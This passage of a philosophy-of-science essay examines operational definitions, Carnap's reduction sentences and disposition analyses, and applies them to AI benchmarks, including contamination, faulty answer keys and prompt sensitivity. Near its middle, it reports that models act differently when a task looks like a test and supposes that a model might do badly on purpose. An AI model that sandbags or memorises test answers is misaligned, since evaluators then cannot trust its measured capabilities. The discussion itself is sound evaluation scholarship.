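The repaired reply still does not explain why people apply the new measure to past cases. Suppose a hospital replaces its test for a disease and finds that some earlier patients never had it, including a woman who has already had surgery. On the convenience view, she did have the disease as doctors then defined it, and they have since adopted a more convenient definition. The hospital could tell her that the old test was inconvenient, but not that it was wrong about her. An operationist can accept this consequence without contradicting himself, but few people who have needed a medical test would.

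### Definitions that are really hypotheses

Perhaps most "operational definitions" are empirical claims rather than definitions. The psychologist Leahey (1980) argued that those used in psychology "are really low-level laws". On this view, the psychology students in Green's example, who define anger by blood pressure, are claiming that angry people tend to have high blood pressure, which could be false. Green agrees that blood pressure is only a fallible sign of anger.

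How a researcher treats exceptions can show which of the two she means. Suppose she has "defined" anger as high blood pressure, and a volunteer with a very high reading says he has just run up four flights of stairs. She will let him sit for ten minutes and measure again. If anger were high blood pressure, running up the stairs would have made him angry, and she would have no reason to wait.

Revising a definition does not prove that it was a hypothesis. Physicists gave up the metre bar without finding that its definition had been false. The reason for the revision matters. The researcher may only be refining a stipulation if she changes her procedure to get more decimal places, but if she changes it because calm people were getting high readings, she has been treating the definition as a claim about anger.

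Hibberd (2019), in *What is Scientific Definition?*, adds that an ability defined by a performance cannot explain that performance. Psychologists use "fluid reasoning" for the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. If fluid reasoning is defined as performance on a test, it cannot also cause that performance. A teacher who says a pupil scored well because she reasons well would then be saying only that the pupil scored well because she scored well.

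Green admits that treating the link as a hypothesis creates a problem. If blood pressure only indicates anger, the researcher has to decide what to make of something nobody can observe, which is the question operationism was meant to remove. She cannot compare blood pressure with anger directly. Leahey's claim implies that the link could be false, but it doesn't explain how to find out. For that, she needs evidence from several such links at once.

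### Twenty-five wrong keys

Suppose 25 of the 500 answers in benchmark W's key are wrong. The key lists 30 minutes instead of 15 for the draining tank, because whoever wrote that answer calculated when the tank would be empty rather than half empty.

A flawless solver gets all 500 problems right and matches the key on 475 of them:

475 / 500 = 95%

A second model was trained on the answer key and memorised it. It matches the key on all 500 answers, including the 25 that are wrong, so it scores 100 percent. If mathematical reasoning is defined as the score on W, the second model reasons better than one that never makes a mistake.

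Only 475 of the keys are right, so any model that scores above 95 percent must have given some wrong answers. A model that scores 98 percent, with 490 matches, must have given at least 15.

An operationist can admit that the answer key is wrong about the tank, since 120 litres draining at 8 litres a minute take 15 minutes however anyone defines reasoning. But he cannot say that the error makes W a worse measure of mathematical reasoning. If he corrects the key, he has a new procedure and therefore a new concept, so on his view the solver's old score of 95 was not too low.

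His better option is to change the definition from the share of answers that match the key to the share that are correct. Errors in the key then become mistakes in carrying out the procedure, like the nurse's. The solver now scores 100 percent and the memoriser 95. This solves the problem of wrong keys, although somebody now has to do the mathematics to find the correct answers. Memorising remains a problem, because if the second model memorises the corrected key, both models score 100 percent and, by the new definition, reason equally well.

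### Coaching for the test

The psychologist Harold Gulliksen addressed a similar problem in testing schoolchildren in *Intrinsic Validity* (1950). A test can still be a good measure of intellectual ability if the coaching that raises a pupil's score also improves her intellectual work in school. But if coaching raises the score without improving her schoolwork, the test is a poor measure.

Suppose two models each score 70 percent on W. A developer trains one on thousands of new word problems and the other on the 500 problems in W with their answers. Both now score 90 percent, so they have improved equally by the score definition. Then someone changes the tank to a 360-litre one that drains at 9 litres a minute. The first model gives the correct answer, 20 minutes, but the second still gives 15.

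An operationist might therefore define reasoning as the score on problems freshly drawn from a large stock, so that no model could have memorised them. This definition is much better, and AI evaluators do something close to it when they keep problems secret. But the operationist has to decide which problems belong in the stock. If they are all about tanks, a model could learn one formula and score 100 percent. He will want to add other kinds of problem because tank problems alone do not test mathematical reasoning, but by his own definition they would.

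### Two benchmarks under repair

AI evaluators call it contamination when test problems or their answers appear in a model's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) found both contamination and faulty scoring in this widely used programming benchmark, which has 500 tasks from public software projects. In each task, a model reads a bug report and changes the code, which must then pass hidden tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older version and filtered out faulty ones. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures.

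It audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent:

- In 35.5 percent the tests were too narrow, so that correct solutions failed. For example, one set of tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentioned.
- In 18.8 percent the tests were too wide. One task described a single fault, but its tests covered three.
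- The other 5.1 percent had miscellaneous faults.

The benchmark therefore has about 82 faulty tasks, or 16 percent of the total, even if the 362 that OpenAI did not audit were all sound. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives Epoch's earlier estimate of the error rate, 5 to 10 percent, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed". If a model could not pass any of the 82 without inside knowledge, a flawless programmer would score at most 83.6 percent, not far above the best score at the time.

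Some models did know details that the task descriptions left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not ask for, and the model mentioned in its written reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three could reproduce details of some original fixes, and Gemini did so in one case from the task's ID alone. Models that had seen a task were more likely to pass its faulty tests, so the memoriser of benchmark W has real counterparts. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark containing these tasks and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had found less contamination.

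In the audit, the engineers read the tests and saw that correct code would fail them. They could call this a fault only because they already had some idea, independent of those tests, of what it is to fix a program. An operationist would say that OpenAI replaced one measure with a more useful one, but the audit did not compare the scores with any other measure of programming or look for more regular results.

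Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes its benchmark of several hundred unpublished math problems, the hardest of which, Tier 4, are research-level. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two repairs from January 2026. The first fixed a fault in the grading program, and Epoch regraded the old answers. The second fixed an error in a problem. Epoch gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored over 10 percent on the tier and adjusted their scores. An operationist can accept the first repair because the program had not carried out the procedure properly. The second is harder for an operationist to justify, because correcting the problem creates a new procedure, which is no reason to change a score that was right under the old one.

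After these repairs, an AI-assisted review in May flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that in June Epoch corrected 12 of the 48 problems in Tier 4 and removed 7, about two in five in total. In the easier tiers it corrected 123 and removed 5. By September AI models had solved every problem in Tier 4 at least once. The Chinese technology site 量子位, in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last one and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. That result would have been hard to interpret before the revision, because when the answer key is wrong, a model is marked correct only if it gives the same wrong answer.

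FrontierMath also allows a rough version of Gulliksen's check. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to many of the problems and solutions, while Epoch holds back the rest. If a model had learned the answers in training, it should do worse on the problems whose solutions Epoch holds back. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares the two sets, using scores from before the June revision. On Tiers 1–3, where OpenAI has all the problems but not all the solutions, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 percent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42 percent of the others. On Tier 4, where Epoch also holds back some of the problems, the figures were 25 and 55 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the comparison gives no clear sign of contamination, but Tier 4 has so few problems that the comparison could easily miss some.

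It is not always clear what should count as contamination. Epoch AI also reports that GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve one of the Tier 4 problems, apparently using a shortcut from a 2011 preprint. A mathematician who found the same preprint would probably get credit for knowing where to look. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, follow the mathematician Terence Tao in treating contamination as a matter of degree. At one end a model reproduces a published solution, and towards the other it recombines known results in ways that can amount to real research. Their benchmark consists of 68 problems that were still open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3 percent), and the other four AIs solved none. They say that contamination remains a problem even in controlled testing on these problems, because much of a solution may already be in the literature.

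## Terms for dispositions, and Carnap's partial definitions

Many scientific terms are dispositional, which means they describe what a thing would do under certain conditions. Examples are "soluble", "fragile" and "poisonous". These terms also apply to things that never meet those conditions, so a sugar lump that never touches water is still soluble. "Able to solve tank problems" works the same way. A model that has memorised benchmark W gets the original tank problem right and the altered one wrong. Most people would say that it could not solve such problems even before anyone altered the tank, because they care about what it would do with a problem it had not seen.

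Disposition terms such as "soluble" each come with a test, which makes them look like the best case for operationism. We can find out whether a lump is soluble by putting it in water and seeing whether it dissolves. But in the 1930s the philosopher Rudolf Carnap showed that defining such a term by its test gives absurd results for anything nobody tests. To fix this, he kept the connection between the term and the test but gave up the idea that the test supplies the whole meaning.

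### The burnt match

Hempel (1958), in *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, gives the general form of an operational definition:

Qx ↔ (Cx → Ex)

In words, x has the property Q if and only if, when x is under test conditions C, it shows the effect E. For "soluble in water", C is being in water and E is dissolving.

The trouble comes from the single arrow. In standard logic, "if C, then E" is truth-functional, which means that its truth depends only on whether C and E are true. It is false when C is true and E is false, and true in every other case:

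| Is x under test? | Does x show the effect? | Cx → Ex | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | true | x has Q |
| yes | no | false | x lacks Q |
| no | yes | true | x has Q |
| no | no | true | x has Q |

The last two rows cover everything that nobody tests, and all of it has Q.

Carnap's example in *Testability and Meaning* (1936–37) is a wooden match that he burnt up completely the day before. It was never put in water and now never can be. The conditional "If the match is in water, it dissolves" is therefore true, because its first part is false, and so the match was soluble by the definition. A chemist who also defined "insoluble" operationally, as not dissolving when in water, would have to call the match insoluble as well.

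Psychologists wrote definitions that seem to have this form. In 1946 Tolman and two colleagues explained what it means for a rat to expect food at a location L. A rat that expects food at L will run down the path that points to L when five conditions hold: it is hungry, it has learnt to run along a certain path, it is now on that path, the path is blocked, and other paths lead off it, one of them straight towards L. Hempel observes that if this is a definition of the form above, every rat that does not meet one or more of these conditions expects food at L, whatever it does. A well-fed rat, for example, would expect food at L and everywhere else in the laboratory.

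An operationist might replace "if" with "and", so that "soluble" means "is in water and dissolves". Then every untested thing lacks the property, and a sugar lump that someone eats dry was never soluble. Carnap considered both versions and rejected them for the same reason. Each settles all the untested cases at once, whereas a scientist wants to leave them open until further research shows which things have the property and which don't.

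### A definition for tested things only

Carnap's repair moves the test condition to the front:

Cx → (Qx ↔ Ex)

What Carnap called a bilateral reduction sentence has the form "If x is under test conditions C, then x has Q if and only if x shows E." For example, if a lump is in water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. This sentence is true of a burnt match that was never put in water whether or not the match was soluble, so it doesn't determine whether the match was soluble.

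Hempel thinks that Tolman and his colleagues had this form in mind. They also explained that to deny that a rat expects food at L is to say that it will not run down that path under the same five conditions. Both the assertion and the denial therefore apply only to rats in the experiment.

As a result, "soluble" has only a partial meaning. If chemists have only this sentence to go on, they can neither say that the match was soluble nor deny it. Carnap called such cases the region of indeterminateness, and he expected scientists to shrink it as they learnt more. If they discovered that two bodies of the same substance are either both soluble or both not, they could conclude that the match was not soluble, because other pieces of wood do not dissolve. The question would remain undecided for a substance that had never been put in water. Carnap admitted that applying such a law involves a decision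 as well as a discovery, because chemists confirm it on bodies they have put in water and then choose to apply it to bodies they never will.

Someone who has a full definition of "soluble" can replace the word with the definition wherever it occurs. A reduction sentence does not allow this, since it gives no replacement for untested cases. Anyone who adopts Carnap's repair has therefore given up claim (a), that the procedure is the whole meaning. He can still hold (b), because the word gets whatever meaning it has from tests and from the laws that extend them. (Some psychologists went on treating dispositional concepts as mere summaries of data, as MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948), in *On a Distinction Between Hypothetical Constructs and Intervening Variables*, treat electrical resistance.)

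Carnap thought partial definitions suited how science develops. A chemist who has fully defined a term must withdraw the definition if she later wants to decide some cases differently. If she has only given a reduction sentence that leaves those cases open, she can add another and keep the first.

### Two tests for one current

Adding a second reduction sentence does more than extend a word's meaning. Physicists can measure an electric current by the silver it deposits from a solution or by how far it deflects a magnetic needle. Let Qx mean that wire x carries at least one ampere. In the first test (C1), the wire's current passes through a silver solution, and the effect (E1) is that at least 67 milligrams of silver settle in a minute, about what one ampere deposits. In the second (C2), a compass needle sits at a fixed distance from the wire, and the effect (E2) is that it turns by, say,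 at least 30 degrees. Then:

1. C1x → (Qx ↔ E1x) (the silver test)
2. C2x → (Qx ↔ E2x) (the needle test)
3. C1x and C2x (suppose the wire is under both tests)
4. Qx ↔ E1x (from 1 and 3)
5. Qx ↔ E2x (from 2 and 3)
6. E1x ↔ E2x (from 4 and 5)
7. (C1x and C2x) → (E1x ↔ E2x) (from 3 to 6, without the supposition)

Line 7 means that whenever a wire is under both tests, at least 67 milligrams of silver settle if and only if the needle turns by at least 30 degrees. Q no longer appears, so the line is a claim about silver and needles that an experiment could refute. If 80 milligrams settle while the needle turns 5 degrees, we must reject at least one of the two "definitions", but logic does not determine which.

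Carnap himself drew this conclusion, holding that a single bilateral reduction sentence has no factual content, because it only lays down how to use a new word, but that a set of them does. The derivation, which holds wherever the two tests can be carried out together, also confirms Hempel's objection to Bridgman that an operationist who defines one word by two procedures has included a law of nature in the definition.

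Even one reduction sentence can assert a fact if it mentions times, as Carnap's sentence for "soluble" does. Under that sentence, if a thing is in water at any time, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves at that time, but "soluble" is not tied to a time. It follows, by the same seven steps with Monday and Friday in place of silver and needle, that anything put in water on both days dissolves on both or on neither. A pill whose coating wears off on Wednesday would refute this, because it would dissolve only on Friday.

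An operationist who wants his definitions free of factual claims can rank the tests, using the silver test whenever the wire is connected to the solution and the needle test only when it isn't. No wire then falls under both sentences at once, so line 7 no longer follows. But suppose the needle stands at 5 degrees, someone connects the solution without disturbing the current, and 80 milligrams of silver settle while the needle stays where it was. By the ranked definition, the wire carried less than one ampere until the solution was connected and more than one afterwards. A physicist would rather say that the needle had been wrong all along, but she can't say so under the ranked definition.

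Hempel later argued that partial definitions need not be reduction sentences. In a 1954 passage quoted in *Some Considerations Concerning "Interpretative Systems"* (Stopes-Roe, 1958), he allows any consistent set of sentences that connects new terms with observational ones, as long as the set is not just a truth of logic. Such a set can introduce several terms together.

### "Would dissolve if"

Most people think the sugar lump is soluble even while it sits in its bowl. They mean that it would dissolve if someone put it in water, and they do not seem to be applying a convention about untested cases. This suggests replacing the truth-functional conditional with a stronger one, so that x is soluble if and only if it would dissolve were it in water. The sugar lump meets this condition and the match does not. Hempel considered a version in which the test leads to the effect "with causal necessity",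 but in 1958 he thought the notion was not clear enough to rely on.

Philosophers have since developed theories of such "would" statements, and the proposal is now called the simple conditional analysis. As *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* states it, something is fragile at a given time if and only if it would break if struck at that time. This is already a problem for operationism, since nobody can observe what an untested glass would have done. The analysis also has counterexamples.

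The philosopher C. B. Martin published the best-known counterexample to the analysis in 1994, though it had circulated for decades. Alan Hájek describes it in *Minkish dispositions*. A dead wire is attached to a machine, the electro-fink, that detects when a conductor touches the wire and instantly makes the wire live. Current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, so according to the analysis the wire is live, even though it is dead while nothing touches it. A machine that works in reverse would cut off a live wire on contact, so according to the analysis that wire would be dead while it is in fact live. In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), David Lewis describes the general pattern, in which the test itself causes the thing to gain or lose the disposition.

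In 1998, Alexander Bird raised cases in which something keeps its disposition but something else blocks the effect. Arsenic is still poisonous when the person who swallows it has also taken an antidote. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it would not break if someone struck the parcel. Philosophers call such a disposition masked.

Carnap's reduction sentences avoid the problem with the wire but not the one with the packed glass. They imply nothing about an untouched wire, because it is not under test, and when a conductor touches the wire, it is live. The packed glass is under test as soon as someone strikes it. Because it does not break, a reduction sentence for "fragile" wrongly implies that it is not fragile.

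In reply to Martin, Lewis proposes, roughly, that a thing is disposed to respond to a test if it has some intrinsic property that, together with the test, would cause the response if the thing were tested and kept the property for long enough. If the dead wire stayed as it is while a conductor touched it, no current would flow, so it does not count as live. According to *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, this solves the problem of finkish cases. It does not solve the problem of masks, since the packed glass keeps its structure throughout and still does not break. Hájek argues that Lewis's account has other counterexamples. The account would not help an operationist in any case, because it defines the disposition partly by an inner property that no procedure has identified.

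Another reply is to describe the test more carefully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry on dispositions, sets out an approach in two steps. The first is to spell out which test and which response a word such as "poisonous" refers to, and only then does the philosopher analyse the disposition. If "fragile" means liable to break when struck without packing, the parcel is no counterexample. But a full list of exclusions would also have to cover glasses under a sorcerer's protection and anything else that anyone might think of. It is tempting to end the list with "and nothing else interferes". Unfortunately, to interfere with a fragile glass is to stop it from breaking when struck, so the definition becomes circular. (Handfield, in *Unfinkable dispositions*, suggests that some dispositions have no localised causal basis and so may be immune to interference. That might help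 with the fundamental properties of physics, but not with glasses.)

Scientists manage with incomplete lists of possible disturbances. According to Hempel, Carnap later accepted that a needle indicates a current only if nothing, such as a magnetic storm, disturbs it. Excluding magnetic storms is harmless because a physicist can check for one without first deciding whether the wire carries a current. But an exclusion is empty if the only evidence of interference is that the expected result did not appear.

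### 62 percent and 81 percent

In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) argue that the capabilities of AI systems are dispositions. The same difficulties arise for these capabilities, as we would expect if they are dispositions.

Suppose a model can reason if and only if, when evaluators run it on W, it scores at least 70 percent. (The pass mark has to be below 100 because, as Saul Kripke pointed out, even people who can add make mistakes, and some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime.) If "when" is read as a truth-functional "if", anything that nobody has run on W can reason, including untested models and bicycles. Carnap's form avoids this by applying only to models that evaluators have run on W.

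Now suppose that one model gets 310 problems right with a short prompt, or 62 percent, and 405 when the prompt tells it to work in steps, or 81 percent. Evaluators who accept either prompt as a test of reasoning hold two reduction sentences:

- If a model runs on W with the short prompt, it can reason if and only if it scores at least 70 percent.
- If a model runs on W with the step-by-step prompt, it can reason if and only if it scores at least 70 percent.

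The first implies that this model cannot reason, and the second implies that it can. Together they imply that any model tested with both prompts scores at least 70 percent on both or on neither, and this model is a counterexample. Defining a separate concept for each prompt would remove the contradiction, with the usual drawback of multiplying concepts.

Evaluators might average the scores instead, and *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) does something similar. It counts a capability as present if average performance over a range of questions and prompts stays well above a baseline and small changes of wording make no difference. The average of 62 and 81 is 71.5, so on the average alone the model counts as able to reason. But adding a third prompt on which it scores 60 lowers the average to 67.7, and the model no longer qualifies. The verdict therefore depends on which prompts evaluators include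 and how they weight them.

A stricter rule requires success on every version. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) treats consistency across equivalent presentations of a problem as part of competence. It adds that a finite test can expose failures but can never certify competence. In Carnap's notation, this is half of a bilateral sentence, Cx → (not Ex → not Qx), in which failure rules out the capability but success does not prove it. Carnap allowed such one-sided sentences, and also allowed different tests for having a property and for lacking it.

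The most lenient rule is the other half, Cx → (Ex → Qx), under which one success is enough to attribute Q and a failure leaves Q undecided. The model that scored 62 and 81 percent passes under this rule but fails under the strict one, so evaluators cannot adopt both.

Results can vary between runs even when the prompt stays the same. Model output is usually partly random, so the same model could pass with 352 correct answers on Monday and fail with 348 on Tuesday. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) therefore defines a capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar problems and conditions. It warns against reading much into a single failure, which may result from ambiguous wording, a random slip or a fault in the program that reads the answer.

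### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists have a reason to prefer the lenient rule, because they follow Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, the way it shows on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to AI. A child's competence is masked if she fails a false-belief test, which checks whether she understands that someone else can be mistaken, only because the wording of the question confuses her. A base model has learnt to continue text but has not been trained to follow instructions. Its competence is masked if it cannot answer in the required format but still assigns a higher probability to the right completion than to the wrong one.

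An evaluator could explain any failure by saying that the competence is there but masked, so this explanation needs the same check as the magnetic storm. Someone must be able to name the obstacle and find it by some means other than the failure itself. The explanation passes for the base model, because researchers can read the model's probabilities without relying on its written answer. It also passes for a model that writes "15 minutes" where W's key has "15", since anyone can look at the answer. If the explanation doesn't pass this check, it adds no information beyond the fact that the model failed.

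Comparisons between people and models also need equal conditions. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that human participants often receive instructions, practice trials and attention checks, while the models get only the question. A model's lower score may then partly reflect the lack of practice.

Like the electro-fink, a prompt can also supply the ability it is meant to detect. The instruction to work in steps contains no mathematics, so it probably brings out something the model could already do. A prompt with fifty worked solutions to problems about draining tanks might teach the model the method. *The Master Key Hypothesis* calls a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. But a long enough prompt can partly replace training, so the distinction will have borderline cases.

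*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), on models that handle images as well as text, avoids the contradiction by measuring three things under three names:

- "Natural capability" is how well the model does a task unaided.
- "Intrinsic capability" is how well it does when the evaluator supplies the correct results of the earlier steps.
- "Resilience capability" is how well it does when the evaluator supplies false ones.

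For the tank, the evaluator could leave the model alone, tell it that half of 240 is 120, or tell it that half of 240 is 130.

Making a task look like a test may also change the result. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave the model GPT-OSS-20B the same tasks with and without wording that resembled an evaluation. The test-like wording made its visible reasoning longer by hundreds of characters, sometimes by more than a thousand, and made it less likely to give only the answer when asked to. Accuracy improved little or inconsistently. A model might even do badly on purpose when it detects a test, and its score would then be poor evidence of its competence.

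Asking for something is also a test condition. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) reports that three models, when explicitly asked for solutions that do not work through cause and effect, supplied them in 80 to 87 percent of trials. This shows that the models can produce such solutions on request, but not how often they would do so unasked. The paper describes these 90 trials as exploratory.

### Harding and Sharadin's analysis

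The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin proposed a conditional analysis of model capabilities in 2024. They start from the lenient rule, which they think most people in the field assume. Under this rule, a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under some background conditions, such as a particular prompt. They object that a model may succeed by coincidence. Suppose a prompt tells the model to answer 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model answers correctly without adding the numbers.

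Their own analysis adds a second "if". A model can do a task if and only if, under some background conditions, the following holds reliably across problems: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it was directed at the task, the model succeeds. They call being directed at the task "trying", without claiming that models have intentions. To test for trying, an evaluator changes the input. The answer to "23 + 34" should change when 23 becomes 24, and should stay the same when the problem is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34". The evaluator discards outputs that fail either check and calculates the success rate on the rest.

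This deals well with the memoriser, which still answers 15 when someone alters the tank problem. The evaluator discards that answer and the rest of its memorised answers. Answers that don't change with the numbers may also explain part of the difference between 62 and 81 percent. Suppose that 100 of the 190 wrong answers with the short prompt are stock replies of this kind. Without them, the model has 310 correct answers out of 400, or 77.5 percent, and passes even with the short prompt.

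But the problem of the burnt match recurs. If a model never tries, the first part of the inner conditional is false on every problem, so a truth-functional reading makes the conditional true every time. By this definition, the memoriser could then do mathematics. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when few attempts remain, but this advice concerns the strength of the evidence and does not correct the definition. A stronger "would" conditional does not remove the difficulty either. They discuss a model with such thorough safety training that no prompt could get it to try to write hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet people would want to say that the training had removed the ability. Their suggested amendment, taken from work on human abilities, requires that there be something the model is actually likely to do by which it would succeed.

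The test for trying also discards too many outputs. A careless model might give one wrong answer to a problem and a different wrong answer when someone rewords it. Those outputs fail the second check, so they count as non-attempts. If a model gives steady, correct answers to 300 problems and wrong answers that vary with the wording to the other 200, its success rate is 100 percent. A pupil who scored 60 percent and said she had not tried on the rest would not get full marks. Harding and Sharadin can reply that the two checks are only one way to test for trying, and they say that evaluators may have to look inside the model.

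They also concede that in translation almost any change to the input calls for a different output, so the second check applies to few cases. And they concede that no test of behaviour can separate two abilities that produce the same behaviour under all conditions, such as understanding a language and being sensitive to which words occur together. An operationist would deny that there are two abilities in that case. He still could not accept the analysis as a definition, because deciding what best explains an output takes judgment, and Harding and Sharadin specify no procedure that settles it in every case.

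### A curve instead of a pass mark

Voudouris and colleagues would measure a capability without a pass mark. Engineers measure fragility by finding the force at which a thing breaks, and evaluators could similarly measure a capability by how the chance of success changes as problems get harder. For arithmetic, "harder" might mean more steps, longer numbers or more carrying. Evaluators must choose these features before the test, because otherwise "hard" only means "what models get wrong".

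On W, they could sort the problems by number of steps and plot the model's success rate for each prompt. The two curves might coincide up to three steps and then separate, which would be more informative than the figures of 62 and 81 percent. Voudouris and colleagues admit that nobody yet has a good theory of what makes problems hard for language models. The curves also don't settle whether the prompt is part of the difficulty or a disturbance, so someone has to decide that.

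They also insist that evaluators specify what they are testing. A fragile glass inside a protective box is still fragile, but the glass and box together may not be. Similarly, a model may be able to produce harmful text even if a product built on it cannot, because a filter blocks such text. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) likewise asks that leaderboards, the public rankings of AI systems, state whether they compare complete systems or models inside the same software, and claim robustness only for the conditions tested.

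## Summaries of data and hypotheses about hidden causes

A wire's electrical resistance is a disposition. If a wire has a resistance of 10 ohms, 20 volts across it will drive a current of 2 amperes, and having that resistance is nothing more than behaving this way. Physicists also believe that the wire contains electrons and that their movement is the current, but someone could accept every measurement of volts and amperes ever made and still doubt that electrons exist.

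In 1948 MacCorquodale and Meehl used these two examples to sort out the concepts of their own field. Psychologists who studied learning in rats wrote about drives, habits and expectancies, and it was often unclear whether these words summarized the rats' behaviour or referred to something inside them. The Yale psychologist Clark Hull wrote of "symbolic constructs, intervening variables, or hypothetical entities" as if they were much the same. Some psychologists used "hypothetical" as an insult. Others argued that if physicists may talk about neutrons, psychologists may talk about the damming up of libido.

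MacCorquodale and Meehl proposed to keep Tolman's term "intervening variable" for concepts like resistance, which only regroup measured quantities. They called concepts like the electron "hypothetical constructs", because these assert that some unobserved thing or process exists. Three questions separate the two:

1. Does every word in the account of the concept reduce to observed quantities, either by a definition or by Carnap's reduction sentences?
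2. If the observed laws hold, must the statements about the concept be true?
3. Can a scientist calculate its amount just by grouping terms in the equations that connect observed quantities?

The answer to each of the three questions is always yes for an intervening variable and no for a hypothetical construct. MacCorquodale and Meehl were less sure about the question on calculation than about the other two, but they could not think of an exception.

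### Habit strength

Their main example is Hull's "habit strength", which represents how firmly training has attached a response to a signal. In Hull's *Principles of Behavior* (1943) it is a product:

H = M × (1 − e^(−kw)) × e^(−jt) × e^(−ut′) × (1 − e^(−iN))

Here w is the amount of reward, t is the delay before the reward, t′ is the interval between signal and response, and N is the number of rewarded trials. M is the upper limit, and k, j, u and i are constants that experimenters estimate from their results. The factors for amount and number rise from 0 towards 1 as rewards get bigger or more numerous, and the two factors for time fall from 1 towards 0 as the intervals get longer.

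Suppose M is 100 and one rat's four factors are 0.8, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.75. Its habit strength is then 100 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 27. Hull named only the whole product. MacCorquodale and Meehl point out that he could just as well have named the last factor, which they call "cumulative reinforcement". Someone else might call the product of the first two factors, 0.72, "reward value" and the product of the other two, 0.375, "practice". The total would still be 27, and every prediction about the rat would stay the same.

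MacCorquodale and Meehl say that there are 15 equivalent sets of intervening variables. They don't derive the number, but it is the number of ways to divide four factors into groups:

- all four together: 1 way;
- three together and one alone: 4 ways;
- two pairs: 3 ways;
- one pair and two alone: 6 ways;
- all four separate: 1 way.

Suppose a critic asks whether cumulative reinforcement really exists. Nobody has said anything about it except that it equals 1 − e^(−iN) and that the rat's responses depend on it in a certain way. The critic can therefore only be asking whether responses depend on the number of rewarded trials as the equation requires, which an experiment can answer. If the equation fits, cumulative reinforcement exists in what MacCorquodale and Meehl call a "trivial sense", and so do reward value, practice and the members of all the other sets. By the same reasoning, nobody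 can accept Hull's experimental results and reject habit strength. Convenience is the only reason to prefer one grouping to another.

One might object that "habit strength" sounds like a state of the animal, while some of the other groupings don't. For example, moving the factor for t′ into the denominator turns it into e^(ut′), and it is hard to see what state of a rat that could be. MacCorquodale and Meehl reply that sounding like a state is not enough. To make habit strength a state, psychologists have to add a claim about what is in the rat. They could do this for e^(ut′) too, perhaps by saying that the signal leaves a fading trace in a circuit of nerves.

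Experiments might still favour one grouping. If a drug halved the factor for delayed reward and left the other three unchanged, psychologists would find it simplest to keep that factor separate. They would probably also begin to suspect that delay works through its own mechanism in the rat, which is a hypothesis that the equation does not contain.

Introducing an intervening variable can also involve a factual claim when several measures are supposed to depend on it. Hull introduced another quantity, reaction potential, and held that it determines how quickly an animal responds, how likely it is to respond, and how long it goes on responding once the rewards stop. MacCorquodale and Meehl note that these three measures must then be perfectly correlated, apart from measurement error, once chance variation from moment to moment averages out. That could easily be false, but it is a claim about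 things psychologists can observe, like the silver and the needle in Carnap's example of the electric current.

### A gas in a box

The law that the pressure of a gas times its volume stays constant at a fixed temperature, PV = K, connects two measured quantities. The kinetic theory derives it from a story about particles. Take a box with sides of length L and a particle of mass m that moves back and forth between two opposite walls at speed s. It hits the same wall every 2L/s seconds, and each bounce changes its momentum by 2ms, so on average it pushes the wall with a force of ms²/L. Dividing by the wall's area, L², gives a pressure of ms²/V. With n particles moving in all directions, each of the three dimensions of the box gets a third of the average squared speed, v², and so:

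PV = nmv²/3

If v² depends only on temperature, the right-hand side is constant at a fixed temperature, and the gas law follows. The derivation assumes that the particles take up almost no room, do not attract one another and lose no energy when they bounce.

The kinetic theory cannot be derived from the gas law. If K is 6, the law does not show that 6 is a third of the number of particles times the mass of each times a squared speed, or that there are any particles. Newton had derived the same law from stationary particles that repel their neighbours. The gas law must therefore be true if the kinetic theory is, but it can also be true if the theory is false. No rearrangement of P and V gives the speed of a molecule either, and the word "molecule" does not refer to anything a pressure gauge shows.

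MacCorquodale and Meehl use the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's term "surplus meaning" for the part of a concept's content that goes beyond the observed laws supporting it. "Molecule" has a great deal of surplus meaning, while "habit strength" has none as long as it means only the product of four functions. If it also means some change in the rat's nerves, Hull's theory could be false even if his equation fitted the data perfectly.

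Hull himself treated inhibition, the tendency not to respond, in both ways. He measured it by how much of it cancels a given tendency to respond, which makes it an intervening variable. But in the accompanying text he described an inhibitory substance that the bloodstream carries away, which makes inhibition a hypothetical construct.

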